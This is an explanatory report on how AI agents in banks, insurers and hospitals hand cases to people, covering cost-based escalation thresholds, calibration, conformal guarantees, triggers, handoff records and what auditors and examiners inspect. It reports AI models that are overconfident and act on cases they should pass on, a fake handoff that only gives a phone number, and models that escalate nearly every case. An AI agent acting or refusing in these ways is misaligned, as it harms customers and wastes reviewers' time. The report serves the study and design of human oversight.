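# Human escalation and handoff paths for AI systems in regulated work, and what auditors expect when the AI fails

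## What is an escalation path, and who inspects it?

An escalation path is how a case passes from an AI system to a person who decides it instead. It includes the software that detects problems, the people who receive the case, any information passed on with it, and the record kept afterwards. Any company with a chatbot has some version of this path, but it matters more in regulated work (banks, insurers, hospitals and other firms that answer to a supervisory authority) because officials can later ask how the firm dealt with a particular customer or patient. A common claim is that these officials care more about the quality of the human fallback than about error-free performance. Testing that claim first requires examining each part of the path.

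In finance, the question comes up most in customer service. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 74% of the financial firms it surveyed were at least piloting AI for customer support, the most common customer-facing use. Many firms now go beyond chatbots that only answer questions and use AI agents, which can also take actions such as issuing a refund. Banking Dive, reporting on a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, says that customer service is the most common use of such agents at banks and that nearly half of banks and insurers are creating jobs for people to supervise them.

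### A running example

In an invented example, a bank's AI agent handles 10,000 customer contacts a day, including disputed card payments. It escalates 8% of them, or 800 a day, to people and closes the other 9,200 alone. One contact comes from a cardholder who does not recognise a $180 payment. The agent can look up the transaction, ask her questions, open a dispute, and credit her account or refuse to.

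A wrong answer does more harm here than in ordinary customer service, where it usually means an annoyed customer and a second call. If the agent wrongly refuses the dispute, the cardholder loses money and the bank may have broken the law. The bank is responsible for the harm whether it built or bought the AI, under what the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance calls a longstanding principle of financial regulation.

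### The parts of the path

Escalation starts with detecting that the agent is in difficulty. Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, has used both software and people for this. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) examines the customer-service agent on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. An algorithm monitored the chats for requests beyond the agent's abilities and for signs that the customer was frustrated or doubtful. Human supervisors could step in on their own judgment before the algorithm reacted. Of 11,069 chats that the agent handled, the algorithm escalated 44.1% for technical reasons and 8.6% for emotional ones, supervisors took over 12.3%, and the agent finished the remaining 35.0% by itself.

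About two thirds of those chats reached a person, compared with 8% at the invented bank. Neither rate alone shows how well the agent works. Alibaba had developed its agent only that May, and a low rate can come from a capable agent or from one that fails to detect its own mistakes.

Wang and colleagues treat each type of escalation as a separate failure mode, a specific way the system can go wrong, described with its cause and effect. At the bank, for example, the agent might mistake a forgotten subscription for fraud and block the card, leaving the customer unable to pay for anything. Once someone has written this failure mode down, staff can look for it.

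Besides detection, the bank needs a rule for when the agent hands a case over, which can be a threshold, a trigger, or both. An escalation threshold is the estimated chance of being correct below which the agent escalates. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) derive it from the labour cost of the person who takes the case and the damage from a wrong action. A trigger forces escalation whatever the agent's confidence. For example, the bank might decide that any customer who asks for a person gets one, or that every dispute above $1,000 goes to staff. Triggers protect against an agent that is confident but wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also point out that an agent faces the choice to act or escalate constantly, even if nobody designed it in, because every reply it sends and every tool it calls is a decision to go ahead without asking.

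The case then waits in a queue, which is easy to leave out of the diagram. If each of the bank's 800 daily cases takes ten minutes, they require about 133 hours of work, or 17 people working eight-hour shifts without breaks. With ten people, the backlog grows every day. Alibaba avoided a shared queue by assigning each of the agent's chats to a specific worker from the start. But workers in the experiment had about three chats open at once on average, so a customer could still wait for attention.

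The handoff is the transfer itself, including everything the person receives about the case. In a cold transfer, the person receives the contact without the context, so the cardholder has to tell her story again. In a warm transfer, the person receives the context too. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) gives commercial examples: Microsoft's Copilot Studio passes the conversation history and relevant variables to a human representative, and Intercom's Fin lets a firm add an AI-written summary. These products deliver the context but don't ensure that the person understands it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a minimal package: the original task word for word, the progress so far, the reason for escalating, the saved state of the work, and the agent's suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion.

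Some replies look like a handoff but aren't one. *SCOPE* (2026), a paper on turning written policies into automatic checks, includes a test for whether a customer-service agent has connected the user with a person. A transfer to a live agent, a ticket that a human specialist will handle, or a message that a person will get in touch all pass. A phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page fails, because the customer has to find help alone. By that standard, an agent that tells the cardholder to ring the number on the back of her card has not escalated her case, even if the bank's managers count it as an escalation.

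The check in *SCOPE* then compares what the agent did with a separate judgment of whether the case needed a person. The agent can escalate needlessly, which wastes staff time, or it can close a case that should have gone to a person, which is a missed escalation. Missed escalations are much harder to find because they are among the 9,200 contacts that no member of staff handled. If they made up 1% of those contacts, the bank would have 92 a day.

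An escalated case should go to a named reviewer, an identified person with the authority, competence and time to decide it. A firm can easily assign someone who lacks one of these. For example, a contractor may understand the dispute but have no authority to grant a refund, or an experienced investigator may have only ninety seconds per case, which is too little time. The reviewer either accepts the agent's proposal or overrides it by changing or rejecting it.

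In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)*, Shahid, Suttie and Black (2026) propose a draft standard for logging work that people and AI agents share. They object that firms may save only the final text of a human edit, so nobody can later see what the reviewer changed or why. Under their standard, the record of an override includes the exact changes and the reviewer's reason. It can also show whether the reviewer only improved the wording of the agent's decision or replaced the decision. They also want the log to distinguish an agent's deliberate "I should not decide this" from a timeout or a crash. At present the two may look the same, which makes it hard to judge whether the agent escalates the decisions it should.

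The record is of little use unless it reaches the people who own the system. If reviewers reject the agent's assessment of subscription payments forty times in a week, the owners should be told and should change the agent or the handoff rule. Otherwise the bank will keep paying staff to correct the same mistake.

Fallback is a wider term than escalation. It covers the people, procedures and older systems that take over when the AI cannot or should not continue, including when the whole agent is down. The invented bank has staff for 800 cases a day but would face 10,000 if the agent were down for a day. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance describes a related danger, "collective forgetting", in which an organisation automates a process and gradually loses the memory and skill to run it by hand.

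### Three places to put the person

Firms place people around an AI system in three main ways, and the vocabulary for them is a mess.

In the strict sense, human in the loop means that a person must approve or review individual AI outputs or actions. In the Australian Government's *Key terms*, a glossary for public agencies, the human reviews inputs and outputs and makes the final decision. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance instead uses "human-in-the-loop" for AI that acts but needs approval, and "human support" for AI that only recommends. At the bank, either version would mean 10,000 reviews a day. Even at one minute each, which is not long to look into a disputed payment, the reviews would take 167 hours, more than the 133 hours for the escalated cases.

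A person can instead receive only the escalated cases. In the running example, staff decide 800 cases and the agent handles the rest with no human involvement. This is far cheaper per contact, but the bank depends heavily on how well the agent chooses which cases to escalate. Neither glossary has its own term for this mixture.

A person can instead supervise the system as a whole and step in when something looks wrong. Both glossaries call this "human on the loop". The supervisor might see a sudden rise in refused disputes and use the kill switch, a control that stops an AI system at once and leaves the process in a safe state. For card disputes, a safe state would mean that open cases go to staff and no half-finished refund gets lost.

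Real deployments combine these. Alibaba's workers watched chats, received the ones the algorithm flagged, and could take over at any time. Wang and colleagues call all of this "human-in-the-loop", so when a bank promises a human in the loop, it helps to ask whether a person sees 10,000 contacts a day or 800.

The law requires a human for some decisions, which narrows the firm's choice. Officials also have doubts about checking outputs one by one. The trade article *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, consider such checks an inadequate way to manage generative AI. They want firms to assign responsibility for the entire process. Industry has trouble with these checks too. At an AI roundtable held by the US Financial Stability Oversight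 Council (FSOC, 2026), participants described challenges in applying human-in-the-loop practices to agents. An agent may look up a transaction, open a dispute and issue a credit within seconds, and it is far from clear which of those steps should require a person's approval.

### Who inspects the path

Banks divide responsibility for the process among three groups, which bankers call the three lines of defence. The first is the business line that runs the process. At the bank this is the card-disputes department, which owns the agent, staffs the queue and hears the complaints. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who work alongside the department and set limits. They might sample contacts that the agent closed alone, or argue that the threshold is too low. The third is internal audit, whose employees report to the board and have no part in running the process. They test whether the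 other two groups do what they claim to do.

Shahid and colleagues give an example of what an auditor might want from an escalation path. An agent proposes a customer credit above a policy limit. A reviewer changes the amount, but the new amount crosses a higher limit, so a second reviewer has to approve it before another agent pays it. Weeks later, an auditor needs to replay the case from assignment to payment, with the reasons. Shahid and colleagues do not claim that a record allowing this would satisfy any particular regulator, and they leave that question to the firm and its regulators.

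External auditors work for an outside accounting firm that the bank hires, and they focus mainly on the bank's financial statements. In the US interagency policy statement *External Auditing Programs of Banks and Savings Associations*, which the Federal Reserve publishes, regulators tell boards and senior managers to maintain effective systems and internal control so that financial reports are reliable. An external auditor would probably take an interest in the dispute agent once its refunds and write-offs were large enough to distort the accounts, but one wrongly refused $180 would be too small to matter.

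Examiners are officials of a supervisory authority who inspect regulated firms. Banks in the United States have several such authorities. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *Bank Supervision by Federal Regulators*, a bank's charter and whether it belongs to the Federal Reserve System determine whether the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation supervises its safety and soundness. Banks are also supervised for consumer protection and fair lending. Insurers and hospitals have their own inspectors, but the distinction between examining and auditing applies reasonably well to them too.

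An audit tests whether controls work or whether the accounts are reliable, and the auditor reports the result to the people who commissioned it. An examination is an exercise of public authority that the bank cannot decline. The OCC's *Examinations Overview* cites federal statute as the basis for examinations and describes a full on-site review, generally every 12 to 18 months, of management's competence, asset quality and compliance with banking regulations. Examiners also conduct separate specialty reviews, including an information technology review to determine whether the records from a bank's automated systems are valid and reliable. That review would likely cover an AI agent's log.

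Examinations also feed into ratings. Teaching material on bank supervision from UNC School of Law (2026) lists the main one, CAMELS, which covers capital adequacy, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to risk. A consumer compliance rating covers the board and management, the compliance program, and violations of law and consumer harm. Neither rating has a component for AI. A badly run dispute agent would most likely count against the bank as poor management or consumer harm, and the model's accuracy would affect the ratings under those headings.

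Examiners also assess a bank's auditors. The OCC (2019) booklet on internal and external audits, part of the *Comptroller's Handbook*, its manual for examiners, has a section on how the agency assesses a bank's audit functions. According to an earlier edition of the handbook, examiners sample internal audit's work to decide how much they can rely on it, preferably from high-risk areas and activities new to the bank. An AI agent that grants or refuses card disputes is a good candidate on both counts. If internal audit has never tested the agent's escalation path, examiners have no audit work to rely on and a good reason to test the path themselves.

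## How is the threshold for handing over a case set?

Anyone testing the bank's escalation path will want to know why the agent sent one card dispute to staff and closed the next one alone. The usual starting point is to compare what the bank would spend if staff reviewed every dispute, including the easy ones, with what it would lose to mistakes if the agent decided them all. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju turn this comparison into a rule that needs two costs and one probability.

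### The cost rule

Suppose a review costs the bank c_l = $6 in staff time, and a wrong action costs it c_w = $120 on average, including the complaint and the repair work. A correct action costs nothing extra. Let p be the chance that the agent's decision on a particular dispute is correct.

If the agent escalates, the bank pays c_l for certain. If the agent acts, the bank pays c_w with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalating is cheaper when

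c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

Dividing both sides by c_w and rearranging gives

p < 1 − c_l/c_w

With the bank's prices, the threshold is 1 − 6/120, or 95%. If the agent has a 90% chance of being correct, acting costs $12 on average, twice the price of a review. At 98%, acting costs $2.40 on average, so the agent should go ahead. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove in their Theorem 1 that this threshold alone minimises the expected cost if the agent's confidence equals its real chance of being correct.

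This derivation assumes that the reviewer is always right. Suppose instead that the reviewer is wrong a fraction e of the time. Escalating now costs c_l + e × c_w, because the bank pays for the review and sometimes for the reviewer's mistake as well. Comparing that with the cost of acting gives a lower threshold:

p < 1 − c_l/c_w − e

If reviewers are wrong 3% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 92%.

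| Chance that the agent is correct | Expected cost if it acts | Cost of escalating, perfect reviewer | Cost of escalating, reviewer wrong 3% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | $12.00 | $6.00 | $9.60 |
| 92% | $9.60 | $6.00 | $9.60 |
| 95% | $6.00 | $6.00 | $9.60 |
| 98% | $2.40 | $6.00 | $9.60 |

The bank should escalate fewer cases when its reviewers are fallible, because a review that sometimes fails is less useful. With e at 3%, the threshold can never rise above 97%, however serious the error, because beyond that point the agent is more reliable than the person.

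e should be the reviewer's error rate on the cases the agent escalates, which are probably harder than average. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) studied a small language model that could pass programming tasks to a larger one. The larger model solved 80.9% of all the tasks but only 55.7% of those the small model had failed. If the bank's staff are wrong on 3% of disputes overall but on 10% of those escalated to them, the threshold should be 85%.

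Costs also differ between cases. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of declining to decide varies, and the cost of an error can vary too. If wrongly crediting a cardholder costs $60 and wrongly refusing her costs $300, an agent with a perfect reviewer needs 90% confidence to credit and 98% to refuse. A single threshold of 95% would send staff too many credits and too few refusals.

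### When the confidence is biased

The bank has only the agent's estimate of p, so the rule works only as well as that estimate is calibrated. Calibration is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. A well-calibrated agent is correct on 95% of the decisions it makes with 95% confidence.

Theorem 2 in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju states that expected cost rises with the size of a constant bias in the agent's estimate, in either direction. An agent with bias μ reports p + μ when the chance of a correct decision is p, so it escalates when p is below the threshold minus μ. If the agent is overconfident by four points, the bank's 95% threshold is effectively 91%. The agent reports 96% for a dispute with a 92% chance of a correct decision, so it acts at an expected cost of $9.60 when a $6 review was available. If the agent is underconfident by four points, the threshold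 is effectively 99%. The agent then reports 94% for a dispute with a 98% chance, and the bank pays $6 for a review to avoid an expected loss of $2.40.

A constant bias is easy to correct, because the bank can measure it and move the threshold by the same amount. For the overconfident agent, a nominal threshold of 99% restores the correct choices. A bias that varies is harder to correct, because no single threshold fixes it. An agent that is four points too confident about subscriptions and four points too cautious about hotel bookings might have no bias on average, yet it would mishandle both kinds of dispute.

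Confident errors do even more damage. In a simulation, Shaikh gave the signals of success to some of the tasks that the weaker model would fail. As the share of failures disguised this way rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, so a manager who watched only that rate might have thought the system was improving.

### Older forms of the same idea

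The cost rule is much older than AI agents. C. K. Chow published a paper on character recognition in 1957, and another in 1970 on the tradeoff between making errors and refusing to decide. Researchers call this refusal the reject option. For example, a machine that can't tell a smudged 3 from an 8 leaves the character for someone else. Chow's rule sets the cost of an error at 1 and the cost of a rejection at c, and the machine decides only when its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives an example where c is 0.2, so the threshold is 80%. It also notes that the exact probability doesn't matter, since 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The bank's rule is Chow's with c equal to 6/120.

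Chow assumed that the probabilities are fully known, but firms rarely know them fully. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule does poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off. Fumera and colleagues proposed separate thresholds for different classes of answer, similar to the separate thresholds for credits and refusals above.

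Later work on selective prediction replaced prices with two measurable quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the system decides, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) credits El-Yaniv and Wiener with the formal theory and Geifman and El-Yaniv with extending it to deep neural networks. Without knowing what an error costs, a bank can use these quantities to ask how many disputes the agent can close while getting at most 2% of them wrong.

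Learning to defer also takes account of who receives the case. Developers train the system and its handover rule together, using records of how the human expert performs. This can produce choices that no single confidence threshold would. Suppose the agent is 94% likely to be right about a suspected stolen card, and the bank's reviewers never get those wrong. Acting costs $7.20 on average and escalating costs $6, so the case should go to staff. Suppose instead that the agent is 90% likely to be right about a gym subscription, but reviewers get 10% of those wrong. Acting costs $12 and escalating costs $18, so the agent should keep the case even though it is less confident. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) likewise warns that plausible thresholds can be suboptimal even for a one-off decision. To use this method, the bank needs records of how both the agent and its staff perform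 on each kind of dispute.

### Fitting a threshold on past cases

A raw confidence score may not be a true probability, so a firm can choose its threshold by testing candidates on old cases with known answers. It runs the agent on these cases and records each confidence score and whether the decision was correct. For each candidate threshold, it adds up what the reviews and errors would have cost, then picks the threshold with the lowest total. It then tests that threshold once on cases it has set aside, because the best result among many candidates is partly due to chance.

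*Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification* (Gupta, 2026) applied this procedure to a public set of 47,837 IT support tickets. A classifier had to send each ticket to one of eight categories or leave it to a person. Gupta set the cost of human sorting at 1 and the cost of a wrong route at 5, so the formula gives a threshold of 80%. But for a simple word-frequency classifier, the best of five candidate thresholds on the past tickets was 60%. The results on the tickets set aside were as follows.

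| Threshold | Average cost per ticket | Share routed automatically | Accuracy of automatic routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (route everything) | 0.763 | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| 50% | 0.510 | 81.0% | 92.1% |
| 60% | 0.472 | 70.5% | 95.0% |
| 70% | 0.494 | 60.1% | 96.8% |
| 80% | 0.556 | 48.7% | 98.2% |
| 90% | 0.673 | 33.7% | 99.4% |

The table also shows why the fitted threshold was 60% when the formula gave 80%. Subtracting one row from the next shows that the classifier was right on about 85% of the tickets it scored between 60% and 70%. Because it was underconfident, these tickets were worth routing automatically. Applying the formula's 80% directly to the scores would have cost about 18% more than using the fitted threshold.

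The procedure selected a 90% threshold for a more accurate neural network with the same tickets and costs. A threshold is therefore specific to a model. If the bank upgrades its agent but keeps the old threshold, it may unintentionally change how many disputes reach staff.

At 60%, the simple classifier cost 38.1% less than automatically routing everything, and wrong routes fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of tickets. Gupta chose the costs for illustration and assumed that people always sort tickets correctly, so a real service desk might well save less. The fitted policy beat both routing everything and escalating everything in 14 of 16 combinations of costs. In the other two, an error cost the same as a review or only slightly more, so there was little to gain from choosing which tickets to escalate.

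A firm can also correct the scores. One method, isotonic regression, replaces each score with the success rate that similar scores had in the past, without reversing the order of the cases. This corrects the general level of confidence but adds no information about which cases are risky. Gupta reports an extreme case in which a language model gave every ticket 100% confidence, and the correction could only lower every score to 48%.

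The hardest part for the bank may be finding the known answers. It has the reviewer's decision for an escalated dispute, which could be wrong, and it may have nothing for a dispute the agent closed unless the cardholder complained. If the bank fits its threshold only on escalated disputes, it is using an unusual 8% of contacts to set a rule for all of them. It also needs people to decide a random sample of the others.

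### What conformal methods guarantee

A threshold that worked well on past cases isn't guaranteed to work on new ones. Conformal methods add a statistical guarantee. In conformal prediction, the system gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and past errors determine how large the sets must be. With a target of 90%, the set will contain the correct answer for at least 90% of new cases on average. For a card dispute, the set might contain "credit", "refuse" or both. Saka uses sets like these to decide which cases a person reviews. The system proceeds if the set has one answer and hands the case over if it has two.

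An agent with a 90% guarantee can still be wrong in 20% of the disputes it decides itself. The guarantee also counts disputes where the set contains both answers, and such a set always includes the right one. If half of the disputes get such a set, the permitted errors, 10% of all disputes, can all fall in the half that the agent decides.

Conformal risk control deals with this by setting the target for the cases that the system decides itself. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that picks a threshold from past cases so that, with 90% confidence, the average error among the decided cases stays below a chosen limit. Kotte also gives the minimum share of cases that any such method must escalate. If the system would be wrong on a fraction m of all cases, and the firm wants at most a fraction α wrong among those it decides, it must hand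 over at least

(m − α)/(1 − α)

Suppose the bank's agent would get 10% of its 10,000 daily contacts wrong if it decided them all, and the bank will accept a 2% error rate on the contacts the agent decides itself. The agent must then escalate at least 8.2% of contacts, or about 816 a day, and that is enough only if it would have got every one of them wrong. The bank escalates 800, so it would narrowly miss the target even with perfect selection. It needs a better agent, more escalations or a looser target.

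Saka, who works at a legal AI company, shows how much review a strict standard can require. The system had to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation in each of 1,000 cases. After tuning, it was 96.8% accurate on the cases it cleared alone, and its mistakes on those cases amounted to 0.5% of all cases. Those two figures imply that it cleared only about one case in six and left the rest to lawyers.

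The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the old ones. Kotte chose thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, in settings where the model's basic error rate exceeded the target. The error limit failed in 14 of these 16 transfers, and a method that adjusted the threshold as results came in did no better. A new type of scam could cause a similar shift in a bank's cases.

Even without a shift, the guarantee holds only on average. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) notes that coverage across all cases doesn't imply coverage within each subgroup. If the bank's agent closes 9,200 contacts and gets 2% wrong, that is 184 errors. Sixty of them could fall on 500 customers with limited English, giving that group an error rate of 12%, compared with about 1.4% for everyone else. The standard guarantee also averages over the possible samples of past cases, but a hospital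 has only the one sample it drew. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) points out that an unlucky sample may lead to poor coverage.

### Triggers that ignore confidence

Even a perfectly calibrated score leaves out a lot. It estimates whether the agent's answer is correct, which is only one of the reasons to involve a person. A firm can cover the others with triggers:

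- The customer asks for a person. The agent may be right about the dispute, but that doesn't settle whom the customer wants to deal with.
- The law protects this type of case. If a statute gives someone the right to a human decision, an agent with 99% confidence doesn't satisfy it.
- The action is irreversible. Staff can usually correct a mistaken credit the next day, but they may never recover money that the agent has wired abroad.
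- The customer shows signs of vulnerability, such as a recent bereavement or a remark that she can't buy food until the money comes back. A wrong refusal would hurt her far more than the average customer behind the $120 figure.
- The agent keeps failing. Each of its replies may look reasonable alone, but a customer who has asked the same question four times needs someone else.

Software can easily read the type of action from the agent's request and block a wire transfer until a person approves it. A customer's vulnerability is harder to detect, because another model has to infer it from what the customer writes. That model will miss some vulnerable customers, and it needs its own threshold, so the problem of setting one is only partly solved.

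Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, describe a customer-service system at a financial platform that uses counters to handle repeated failure. A language model reads each message and can signal that the customer may need a person. Program code tracks how often the agent has asked for clarification, as well as the customer's handoff requests. The code applies a fixed policy to decide whether to escalate, so the language model can't keep asking questions indefinitely. The code resets the record when the customer changes the subject.

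This avoids a handoff every time someone types "agent", but it also means that one request for a person may not be enough. Because of the reset, if the limit were three failed turns, a customer with three different problems could have two failed turns on each and never reach a person. Wu and colleagues treat the limits as settings and don't test them, so their results don't show whether a bank should escalate after two failed turns or five.

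A low confidence score also doesn't identify the problem. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) shows that a content-moderation model can produce separate signals for inconclusive evidence and unclear policy. In that design, cases with missing evidence go to senior reviewers, while unclear policies go back for revision. At the bank, a missing merchant record and a refund policy that doesn't mention gift cards might both produce 70% confidence. An investigator can look for the record, but the gap in the policy will keep causing the same dispute until someone rewrites it.

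### Escalating in the middle of a task

In practice the agent handles a case in several steps, rather than making the single decision assumed so far. It looks up the transaction, asks the cardholder a question, opens a dispute and only then grants or refuses the credit. It could hand over the case at any of these points. If it hands over immediately, it gives up on cases that one more question would have settled, but if it waits, it may waste the customer's time or do something that staff can't undo.

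Shaikh treats this as an optimal-stopping problem, the problem of deciding when to stop gathering information and commit. After each step, the system updates its estimate of the chance that it will finish the task correctly. It then compares the cost of handing over now with the expected cost of taking another step and choosing again. Working backwards from the last step, where there is nothing more to learn, gives the best policy.

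At the last step, the threshold is q − γ/L, where q is the chance that the recipient is right, γ is the cost of the handover and L is the cost of an error. This is the same as the bank's rule for a fallible reviewer, with q equal to 1 − e. Earlier thresholds can be very different. In a simulation with 40 steps, the best threshold rose from 2% to 8%, then jumped to 75% at the end. Each step added useful information at little cost, so continuing was better unless failure was almost certain. The optimal policy handed over 40% of cases and reached 96.0% accuracy, compared with 68% and 93.4% for a simpler rule that ignored the value of future information.

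Shaikh also tested the idea with real models on 257 programming tasks, but used one constant threshold, so only theory and simulation support the changing thresholds. In this work, the agent hands cases to a stronger model, not a person. A person takes longer to answer, costs more, and has to read what the agent has already done. With a higher handover cost, the same mathematics would favour fewer handovers.

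A bigger difference is that a bank's agent can move money. Each step in the simulation only produced more text, so waiting did no harm beyond using a little more computing. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* notes that timely deferral is more valuable when early errors are irreversible, and that a handover is most useful before the agent commits to anything. For the disputed $180, the agent could reasonably look up the merchant and ask the cardholder about subscriptions while still only 70% sure, but it should apply the full threshold before it refuses her claim. Asking her a question is not an escalation, since the agent keeps the case, and it makes sense only when the answer is likely to be worth the trouble.

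### Harms without a price

The cost rule needs a figure for c_w, but any figure looks absurd for some harms, such as when a health insurer's agent wrongly denies a claim and the patient goes without treatment. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju concede that their rule assumes known, fixed costs, which firms may not have.

A firm that does fill in a number may choose the one that is easiest to measure. Bachar and colleagues priced a review by the reviewer's time and hourly wage, and an error by the revenue the firm would lose when customers left. That may be good enough for content moderation, but it would be perverse for an insurer, which loses no such revenue when it wrongly denies the claim of a patient who can't change insurers. If the insurer valued that error at $12 and a review at $6, its agent could deny a claim without review when it was only 50% confident in the denial.

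The usual reply is that firms can set hard limits instead of pricing these cases. The insurer can let its agent approve claims but not deny them, and send every proposed denial to a named reviewer. In their ethics statement, Wu and colleagues similarly call for human review paths for automated decisions with a high impact on users. A firm can also limit how often harm occurs. *CORA* (2026) applies conformal risk control to agents that operate phone apps, and aims to keep the rate of harmful actions within a limit the user sets.

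Hard limits get around the missing price, but the cost rule alone doesn't justify them. However large c_w becomes, the threshold only approaches 1 − e. If the agent is right about 99% of denials and reviewers are right about 97%, the rule leaves denials with the agent whatever the value of c_w. An insurer that sends them all to people needs another reason. The law may require it, or the insurer may want patients to have an accountable person to argue with. The insurer may also doubt that the 99% holds for unusual patients, which is reasonable because the error limits in Kotte often failed on unfamiliar data.

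A hard limit also reflects a judgment about how much risk is acceptable, even if nobody writes it down. A bank that sends every dispute above $1,000 to staff has accepted some chance that the AI will get a $999 dispute wrong.

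## Do language models hand over the right cases?

The bank can use the cost rule to work out when its agent should escalate, but a language model doesn't automatically follow that rule. The model reads a case, makes a judgment, and either continues or escalates to a person, often without information about what an error or a review would cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured what models do in that position.

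### The experiment

The study covered eight models, two from each of four families. The four main tasks used large records of human decisions: whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether crowd-workers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer would rate higher. A fifth task, about whom a self-driving car should save in an accident, was a robustness check. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the recorded human decision.

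Each test had two turns. In the first, the model read the case and a statistical hint, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju call the signal, and made a prediction. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model can use this to estimate how accurate its prediction will be. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose either to implement it or to escalate the case to a human.

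Since the signal gives the accuracy, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could see how each model's escalation rate changed with accuracy. They fitted a straight line to the results to find the accuracy at which the model would escalate half of its cases, which they call the implicit threshold.

| Family | Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen | Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5-nano | 91% |
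| GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Llama | Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama | Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mistral | Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 24B | 85% |

A threshold above 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate most cases even if its predictions were certain to be right. All eight models escalated less as accuracy rose. The threshold doesn't consistently rise or fall with model size. The larger Qwen model's threshold is 25 points higher than the smaller one's, while the larger GPT-5 model's is 38 points lower.

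None of these thresholds is wrong in itself, because the models weren't told the costs. But the bank needs a threshold of 95%. GPT-5-mini would usually act on a dispute with a 60% chance of a correct decision, accepting an expected cost of $48 to avoid a $6 review, while Llama 3.3 70B would escalate more disputes than the staff could review.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju estimated the models' confidence in their own accuracy by removing the stated accuracy and measuring how often each model escalated. If a model escalated as often as it had with a stated accuracy of 90%, they took 90% as its self-estimate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The inference is indirect, since removing the stated accuracy might change more than the model's confidence. Still, the average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while real accuracy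 averaged only 75% to 80%.

Averages can also hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate of 80% was close to its real accuracy of 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. Overconfidence is also a poor guide to how readily a model acts. Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate of all and was among the most reluctant to act, so a bank has to measure both overconfidence and readiness to act.

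By contrast, the six models tested on the self-driving dilemmas escalated between 68% and 100% of them, with or without the signal. Escalation seems to depend on the kind of question as well as the odds of being right.

### Telling the model what an error costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct the behaviour of two models. They told the models that a wrong action is four times as bad as an escalation, and also let them reason for longer before answering. That ratio puts the right threshold at 75%, so they counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when its accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

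| Remedy | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stated cost | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The Qwen model needed both remedies. With reasoning alone, it predicted better but escalated less, so it gained nothing overall. GPT-5-mini benefited from either remedy alone. Even with both, it got about one decision in eight wrong, in a test that included an estimate of its accuracy.

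Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, worked better. Each example showed the model how to read the accuracy from the signal and apply the cost rule to it. Qwen3.5-9B then made the right choice at least 98% of the time on every dataset and with every wording of the costs, including on the film task, which the training had left out.

By then the task was little more than reading a number and multiplying it. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju removed the signal, the model's score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used an accuracy figure it had made up, typically between 75% and 85%.

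Even the 84% score overstates how well the model chooses, because the test averages over six cost ratios, from 2 to 50, and at the extremes almost any estimate of the accuracy leads to the right choice. At a ratio of 4, where the right choice depends on the case, the model scored between 48% and 68%, compared with 50% for choosing at random.

The bank's agent would be in the same position, because nothing in a real dispute tells it how accurate it is. An error costs the bank 20 times as much as a review. If the agent assumed it was 80% accurate on every case, it would calculate that acting costs as much as four reviews on average, and it would escalate everything.

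The bank could build its own signal from its records, for example by telling the agent that it has been right on 97% of past subscription disputes. Shaikh argues that a system has to learn such estimates from past cases with known outcomes, and that improving them matters more than refining the decision rule. This takes a lot of data, because Shaikh's upper bound on the extra loss from imperfect estimates shrinks with the square root of the number of those cases, so halving the bound requires four times as many.

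### Newer agents that can take actions

All eight models are well behind the best ones available in December 2026, so their exact thresholds are a poor guide to a current agent's. Several tests of newer models came out in the second half of 2026, but none covers the strongest models now on sale.

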